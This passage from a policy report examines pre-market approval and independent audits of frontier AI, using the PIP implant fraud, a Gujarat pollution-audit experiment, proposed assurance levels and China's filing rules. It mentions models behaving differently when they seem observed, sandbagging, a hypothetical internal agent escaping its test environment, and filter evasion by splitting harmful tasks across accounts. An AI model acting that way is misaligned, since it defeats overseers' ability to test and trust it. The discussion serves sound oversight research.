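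*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model with the record of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft types. The paper counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. This figure somewhat overstates the success of certification. It covers only flights in the United States, so it excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a type the FAA had certified. The American record is also partly due to good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control.

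Drugs differ from general-purpose AI in more basic ways. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, at a stated dose, in a stated group of patients, so a trial can test the drug against one main measure, such as deaths within two years. Larkfield's model has no single purpose, so no single measure would be enough. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a use the FDA never approved, but nearly every use of a general-purpose model would be of this kind.

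The molecule in an approved drug also stays the same as in the trial, whereas Larkfield's updates would soon make its model different from the one tested. The three phases of a drug's trials take from about two years to more than six, and a model held back that long would be obsolete by the time it was released.

Patients in a drug trial do not try to make the drug dangerous, whereas some of the worst harms people fear from AI would come from a few determined users, such as criminals who want help with a cyberattack. A sample of 3,000 ordinary volunteers might not include any such user, so adversarial testing is a better way to find those harms. A trial with real users is more useful for finding common harms, such as bad advice that people believe.

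*Certified Safe* lists several difficulties, including internal use, the crudeness of computing thresholds and the possibility that the process would slow American innovation. The most serious is that somebody would have to write a complete list of requirements and find a reliable experiment for each. The report therefore calls for work on better evaluation methods, and on what would make a model ready for release, to begin before any approval scheme does.

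The FDA's history partly supports requiring approval for AI before good methods exist, since the requirement to show that drugs worked came 24 years after the first approval law. But in 1937 a laboratory could already detect the poison in Massengill's medicine once someone asked it to, so a law that made companies run such a test was bound to help. The same argument works for some dangers of AI, such as skill at breaking into computers, because usable tests exist. For others, approval would mean little because no one yet knows what to measure.

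### The breast implants that passed

The EU has no equivalent of the FDA for most medical devices, and relies on notified bodies to certify the riskier ones.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection, in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also submitted the design of its silicone implants on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it on 15 March.

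The design file specified a particular brand of gel, but a criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using a different, industrial gel from October 2002. TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. TÜV's auditors looked at procedures and at orders for raw materials. They made no unannounced visits and, on the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, never had the implants tested.

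French public inspectors uncovered the fraud when they visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants did not contain the gel described in the file. PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month, and a court later convicted its managers of fraud. The gel PIP had actually used could cause inflammation, and the implants tended to rupture early, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that about 30,000 women in France had PIP implants and that more than 18,000 of them had the implants removed. Worldwide, around 400,000 women had PIP implants.

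TÜV could have become suspicious of PIP without laboratory tests. PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none in 2004. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), pointed out that these figures were in accounts the auditors could see. According to the Cour de cassation, a lower court in a companion case had concluded that the auditors should have spotted the mismatch during a three-day audit in November 2004.

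TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounded because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier. An auditor would have had to separate the orders, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for stocks and cancellations. TÜV said this went well beyond the sampling a notified body normally does. That argument has some merit for a routine visit, less for the highest class of device, and little for a year with no purchases at all.

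The litigation lasted a decade. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation quashed that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. German courts had rejected patients' claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. One of the German patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device, but left it to national law to decide whether they can sue. According to Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, a notified body has no general duty of surveillance, but must take all necessary steps when there are signs that a device may break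 the rules.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault. The missing gel was one sign that should have led to an unannounced visit. There were others in TÜV's own reports, where auditors had recorded serious and repeated departures from the approved procedures on sterilisation and complaints, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The court also criticised TÜV's increasingly close relationship with PIP. According to TÜV's appeal, the lower court's examples included two auditors who took part in audits and also handled the financial side of certification. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, according to the Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024).

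Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case "heavily influenced" the revision of the EU's device rules. The revised regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each maker unannounced at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities a maker buys with the quantities it sells as finished products. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same maker for more than three years in a row. The maker still chooses and pays the notified body.

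In the PIP scandal, the client set out to deceive, and the examiner's rules directed it to procedures and paperwork. The paid examiner may also have ignored problems, as is often said, but a single scandal is not enough to separate these causes. The case does show why an AI auditor should confirm that the model on sale is the one the testers examined.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards of the same general kind as those in Illinois's AI audit law. For instance, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report.

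The pollution audits had little credibility. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) quotes auditors and factories as saying that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently recording readings they had never taken.

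The economists and the regulator took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the rule and, by lottery, put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
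3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Late in the second year the engineers also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

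Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80%. For suspended particles, however, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants in the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

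Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest audits changed behaviour where factories had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

### What the experiment can and cannot settle

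Most evidence about paid auditors cannot rule out that firms with independent auditors behave better only because good firms prefer independent auditors. The lottery in Gujarat removes this explanation, because chance alone decided which plants had auditors assigned to them under the new system. The new system might still have attracted better auditors, but Duflo and colleagues could check this because 15 audit firms worked under both systems in 2010. The same firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. The researchers could also compare both groups' reports with the engineers' repeat readings, which were close to the true pollution levels.

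The experiment does not isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers tested the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor on a fixed fee can still take a bribe if there is no risk of a repeat check, and repeat checks do little good if factories can go on hiring the lenient firms. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but there was no separate lottery for it.

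Gujarat adopted only part of the reform package. Since 2015 the state has used software to assign auditors at random and has set their fee. But it still had no independent repeat checks in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), which suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may be the reason. If Duflo and colleagues are right about how the parts work together, these checks are among the most important. They roughly estimated that the full reform would cost $1,300 per plant and bring benefits of $7,300, so leaving out the checks to save money does not seem worthwhile.

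An AI regulator could copy random assignment and the central pool fairly easily. Developers would pay a levy into the pool, and a public body would pick the auditor and set the fee. However, there would be fewer auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year for a few hundred similar plants, whereas the AI Office's workshop drew on 20 organisations, some of which may know biology but not cyberattacks. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might have to last longer than a year where starting with a new client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments risk the kind of closeness that developed between TÜV and PIP.

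The bigger obstacle is measurement, because paying auditors for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare their results with. The Indian limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the engineers used the same instruments, so a gap between their readings meant that something was wrong. But suppose one team reports that Larkfield's model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks and a second team gets 30%. The first team may have been protecting its client, or the second may have written better instructions for the model, given it more attempts or connected it to better tools.

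Part of the method would still work for AI models. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, with the same instructions and tools, and the scores ought to agree apart from some random variation. This would catch invented or careless results, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but it would not show whether the teams had run the right tests.

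## What an auditor would examine in a general-purpose model

The most detailed plan for what to examine comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 proposal covers frontier developers that keep their weights private. Auditors would judge a developer against the law and good industry practice as well as its own policies, because a developer might claim only to have thought about safety.

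The proposal leaves others to set the safety standard. Existing laws mostly require a developer only to have some kind of safety policy, and pre-market approval would need to require more than that.

### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with weapons. The second is behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files. The third, information security, covers theft of model weights or users' data and sabotage of the model. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

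To check the list, they went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms linked to AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that involved narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. This is a reasonable check against past harms, but it can't show whether the list covers new ones.

They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand tasks over to AI. No test of Larkfield's model would show what it will do to the labour market, so leaving them out seems sensible for an audit.

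Emotional dependence is also hard to test for before release because it can take weeks of use to develop. Of the rules that Brundage and colleagues compared, the California and New York laws on frontier AI leave out the social category, and the EU's Code of Practice covers it only in part.

### The company as well as the model

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about its developer, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe several ways this could happen. Larkfield's main chatbot might be well controlled while a version for a business partner has weaker filters. Or Larkfield might connect the right model to a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit but before launch.

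Components that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when other software leads it through a long series of steps. A developer might protect its public API well but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

The lead auditor should examine the developer's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes decisions and how. The hardware matters partly because records of its use can reveal models the developer hasn't disclosed.

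A whole-company audit is an awkward basis for approving a single model before market release. Weak server security could delay a model that is no more dangerous than the last one, while Larkfield kept using the new model internally. Examining the entire company before every release would also be wasteful. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger a narrower review, and software would continuously monitor the API for changes in behavior. A pre-market audit could use the yearly findings and examine only what is new about the model awaiting release.

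### Four levels of assurance

The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels the auditor verifies more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | A claim it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an API, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
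| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internal activity; samples of training logs and data; safety files; decision records; staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | No undeclared training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
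| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1 the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says, and the result would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first examples is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year.

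An AAL-2 auditor checks samples, so it can miss cherry-picked results. Suppose Larkfield's safety file reports 100 test results, ten of them cherry-picked, and the auditor reruns ten at random. The auditor has about a 67% chance of rerunning at least one cherry-picked result. If Larkfield has cherry-picked only two, the chance falls to 19%. An auditor can improve these odds by choosing the results that matter most to the release.

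Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Time is probably a bigger problem than money for Larkfield, which wants to release its model in eight weeks. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so the auditors would have to start during training.

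The two highest levels are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor cannot prove that nothing is missing. An employee can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and switching off one safety feature may leave little trace. Companies could offer rewards to whistleblowers, and researchers are working on "proof of training", a way to show mathematically how a developer used its chips. But the records an auditor would need to settle such questions also contain the developer's most sensitive secrets. Even complete information would soon be out of date without constant monitoring.

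Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant for tasks such as checking whether the United States and China are following a safety agreement. In the meantime, audits before release could catch mistakes and carelessness but would often miss determined fraud like that of the breast-implant maker PIP.

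### An audit of Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield agrees to an AAL-2 audit that starts during training. Brundage and colleagues list the evidence auditors could ask for but do not say which findings should block a release. They also expect developers to fix many problems before the final report. The blocking findings below are examples of what could count as failure at a release gate.

The auditors start with the training records, which include the history of saved versions, a description of the training data and logs of how Larkfield used its chips. Larkfield says that training took 3 × 10^25 operations. With 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that would take about 90 days. If the logs show the chips fully busy for 150 days, the extra 60 days amount to about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train another model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Failed runs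 or customer use might explain the difference. If Larkfield cannot explain it, the release should wait, because the auditors don't know what else the company has built. Real accounts are messier, and auditors at the lower levels would have to take much of the chip data on trust.

The auditors next examine the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. They trace each claim to the test behind it. If the main tests were run only on an earlier version of the model, the safety case doesn't support releasing the current one.

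For the dangerous-capability evaluations, the auditors need a version of the model that Larkfield has not trained to refuse requests, because a refusal could otherwise look like inability. They run their own private tests, give the model good tools and several attempts, and repeat some of Larkfield's tests. Larkfield states in its file that the model cannot break into a company network unaided, but the auditors' version does it in three attempts out of ten. If Larkfield's own policy requires stronger safeguards for a model with that ability, the model fails the audit until those safeguards are in place.

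The auditors then attack the safeguards. They read the filters' settings and Larkfield's standing instructions to the model, and try to get past both. They also split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and send them from different accounts, which can defeat a filter that checks one conversation at a time. If two testers get working attack code in an afternoon, the release should stop until Larkfield has fixed the flaw and the testers have tried again. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better-funded criminal might succeed where the testers failed.

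Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without these safeguards. Auditors examine who can copy the weights, what the access logs record, and how far professional security testers got when they tried to break into the servers. If a contractor's account could download the weights without setting off an alarm, that would be a reason to stop the release.

Larkfield's engineers probably use a version of the model with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than customers will get. An auditor would examine a list of these internal uses, with the permissions and incident reports for each. If an internal agent had twice escaped its test environment and Larkfield had never found the cause, that finding would be directly relevant to the release, because the public version comes from the same training and may have the same fault.

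Interviews can show whether the documents describe what people really do. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." If several of Larkfield's testers separately say that a manager told them to leave a bad result out of the safety file, and the test logs contain that result, the auditors cannot rely on the rest of the file. A single unsupported complaint should lead to more questions but not a refusal.

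To assess governance, the auditors read the release checklist, the minutes of board meetings and the messages in which staff raised concerns. These records should show who can delay a launch and whether anyone has. Larkfield would fail the audit if it had raised its danger threshold after seeing the test result, or if managers had overruled the head of safety without recording a reason.

Complaints from users of the previous model are evidence about the social risks. If users reported that it encouraged self-harm late in long conversations, and the new model does the same in tests, Larkfield has a known defect to repair.

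Larkfield may refuse some of these requests. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason. If release depended on the audit, an unexplained refusal could therefore delay the launch.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides auditors' access into access to the model, information about it and time to work. Developers often limit all three. Two respected evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's July 2026 test accident could not query the main model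 involved.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to. A neural network processes its input in stages, called layers, and the intermediate results are its internal activity. The researchers first gave probes only the model's final answer, then added the numerical scores behind it, and then added the internal activity, layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which stood in for the auditor's computing power.

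One task was to have the probe measure unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. Unfairness here meant the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, which an auditor can estimate from enough outputs alone. Quadrupling the number of random queries generally halves the sampling error in such an average.

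The researchers also tested whether probes could catch a developer that sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input, which they simulated with 1,500 small classifiers. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answer stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had, so more data could not replace further access in this test. Access to the numerical score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. A dishonest developer might fake the internal activity too, but Goyal and colleagues argue that many consistent layers are harder to fake than one answer.

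The last task used four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). The probes had to distinguish lies from honest replies in conversations where the model had been instructed to deceive. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to one layer and only 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's internals (0.90). With one layer and 3,000 conversations, the score reached 0.98.

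With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model picks a different answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More data or deeper access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor who relied on such a probe could draw a confident but wrong conclusion about Larkfield's model.

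The experiments cover three narrow questions with known answers, two of them on tiny models, so they cannot show how much access an auditor needs to test for cyberattack skills. They do suggest that a law should not require the same level of access for every test. An auditor can measure unequal treatment from outside the model if the developer allows enough queries, but needs to see inside it to check for certain kinds of cheating.

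Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others came closer to that situation by having auditors search a language model for a hidden objective that the organisers had planted. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only API access did not. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but only one team was limited to the API, and a more skilful one might have succeeded. The comparison also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, and a developer could share the training data without sharing the weights.

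Charnock and colleagues propose giving auditors more access when more is at stake. Black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would call for substantial information and grey-box access, which shows part of the model's internal activity. They would keep white-box access for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and these levels are one attempt at a definition. But to choose a level, someone has to estimate how much the model's ability has grown before the audit that would measure it.

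### Protecting trade secrets

Larkfield has good reasons to worry about what auditors see. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. An auditor who works for several developers might accidentally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest auditor could use the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack.

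Some protections need no new technology. Auditors can work at Larkfield's offices, on its computers, using temporary accounts that open only the files they need. Larkfield can divide the most sensitive material among different auditors, and contracts can penalise leaks. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site work for security, but they expect governments to resist letting foreign evaluators into sensitive sites. They also warn that confidentiality rules should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

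Larkfield could build an interface for remote work that runs the auditors' analysis on Larkfield's servers and returns only the results. The auditors could then study the model's internal activity without holding a copy of the weights.

A stronger option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. It would hide the weights from the auditors and the tests from Larkfield, which then could not train the model to pass them. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep inputs private, but did not know whether they would work for models with billions of parameters. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried such a system by January 2026, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

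Other methods are further from practical use. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for large language models. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but researchers still have to make them efficient enough for frontier models. They also work only for statements chosen in advance, so they would be better suited to checking a stated training limit than to an open-ended search for hidden faults.

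Trade secrets justify rules about where and how auditors work, but they are a poor reason to refuse access altogether. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already see similarly valuable secrets under such rules.

### When the tests mislead

A test may not measure what its name suggests. A quiz about viruses, for example, measures what a model can recall, not how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, imitate real conditions and, as Bogen also advises, set the criteria for success in advance. They also want companies to promise not to train on the auditors' tests. To check for this, auditors can plant distinctive text in their test material and later look for signs that a model has learned it. These steps make a result more trustworthy, but a test still shows only the minimum a model can do, because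 a better method might bring out more.

Models may also behave differently under examination. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that frontier models adapt to who the user appears to be, according to Krywko. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. An auditor who resembles a lab employee might therefore see more careful behavior than a customer would.

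Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do this, so auditors have lost one way to notice the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve it.

Chiodo would sample what models do when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems in advance. An audit probably needs ordinary samples for common behaviour and deliberate attacks for rare dangers. Brundage and colleagues would also have AAL-2 auditors look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. This method does not yet seem reliable, because lie detectors have failed on new kinds of lie. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from very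 sophisticated plans to undermine an audit, and that minimum period has now passed.

Brundage and colleagues propose a live certificate, so that findings lapse when an update undermines them. It lists the model version, safety settings and means of access it covers, and states which changes would downgrade it or trigger a review. Some tools can already detect changes to a model's weights through an API, though researchers do not yet understand their limits well. Few have studied whether outsiders can detect a changed filter or instruction. The larger gap is that nobody has agreed how big a change must be to affect the certificate. Until a regulator sets that threshold, Larkfield and its auditors would have to negotiate it in each contract, and Larkfield would have an interest in setting it high.

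### Finding and accrediting auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had about 15 to 20, and the UK's AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. By that standard, few organisations could audit Larkfield on their own.

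Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit and hires specialists in subjects such as biology or network security. An accreditation programme would test auditors' basic knowledge of AI, audit methods and ethics, and offer further qualifications in particular fields. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues also want to train university researchers as auditors, since many already have the technical skills.

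Independence will be hard to protect in such a small field. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so the proposal would bar lead auditors from holding any in the company they examine and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay below 15%, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size, and there may not be enough developers. AI auditors may therefore have to take other kinds of work, or regulators may have to accept a higher limit. This problem is separate from the question of who pays, which the Gujarat experiment addressed.

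In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. This would solve many access problems, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". One safeguard against this would be to rotate the evaluators, as the EU now requires for lead auditors of medical devices. Chiodo also objected to Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact sensitive material, although Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

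Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to set standards for financial auditors and inspect their work. An AI version could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. It could also measure how often qualified auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which a regulator should want to know before relying on one auditor's verdict to decide whether a model goes on sale.

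## China: registration before public launch

Since 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has been able to test chatbots before they open to the public in mainland China and hold back any whose answers it finds unacceptable. Companies must therefore satisfy the regulator before launch, but they do not need a third-party audit.

### Which services go through the gate

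Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

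Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This roughly means services that could sway or organise large numbers of people, but officials read it broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes how the system worked in 2024, based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. It reports that the requirement generally applied to all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

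If Larkfield were a Chinese company, it could train its new model and let its engineers use it without filing anything, but it would have to file before opening its chat app to the public. The two thousand small software firms that build on the model would have less to do. An app that directly calls a model already on the national list only has to register with a local office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). This is a sensible way to handle one model inside many products, since officials examine the shared model once.

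Besides internal use, the registration requirement seems to leave out the publication of model weights. The technical standard behind the filings is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260. It defines a provider as someone who offers a service through interfaces for users or programmers, and does not mention downloads. If that reading is right, the requirement covers services, which a company can withdraw, but not published weights, which it can't recall.

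### How a service gets approved

Article 17 refers companies to older rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or news story. Those rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch, so the article does not require companies to wait for approval. According to Bit Wise, regulators added a second, much harder procedure for generative AI, with little formal basis. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

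The company normally begins with the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. It then assesses its service against the technical standard or hires a third party to do so. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legality must sign the report. The company files through the local office of the CAC and attaches its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

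The company also sets up test accounts so that officials can question the model themselves, which gives them black-box access. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run these tests or only forward the documents to the national regulator. Some lawyers said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, but nobody could name the agencies. If the testers are not satisfied, the company trains the model further and tries again, sometimes several times. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number.

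Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, reported that many firms merely register with local offices, while Matt Sheehan, another scholar in the field, wrote that regulators withhold their acceptance until they are satisfied, as in a licensing system. Both may be right about different firms, because an app built on an approved model goes through an easier process than a new model. Sheehan's description better fits a developer like Larkfield.

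A company never formally fails, and the regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the process. But research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them to the public.

Approval times are also hard to estimate. The Interim Measures set no deadline, and the CAC's notice gives totals but no waiting times. Apple's AI features, available to American customers since October 2024, received Chinese approval only in July 2026, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. Apple will reportedly offer them with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba, and arranging those partnerships may explain part of the delay. For Larkfield, which plans to launch in eight weeks,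 the lack of a deadline could be worse than a long but predictable wait.

### What the standard tests

The 2024 standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls core socialist values, and they include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the image of the state, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company must write its own test questions and meet the following thresholds.

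| Check | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the risks |
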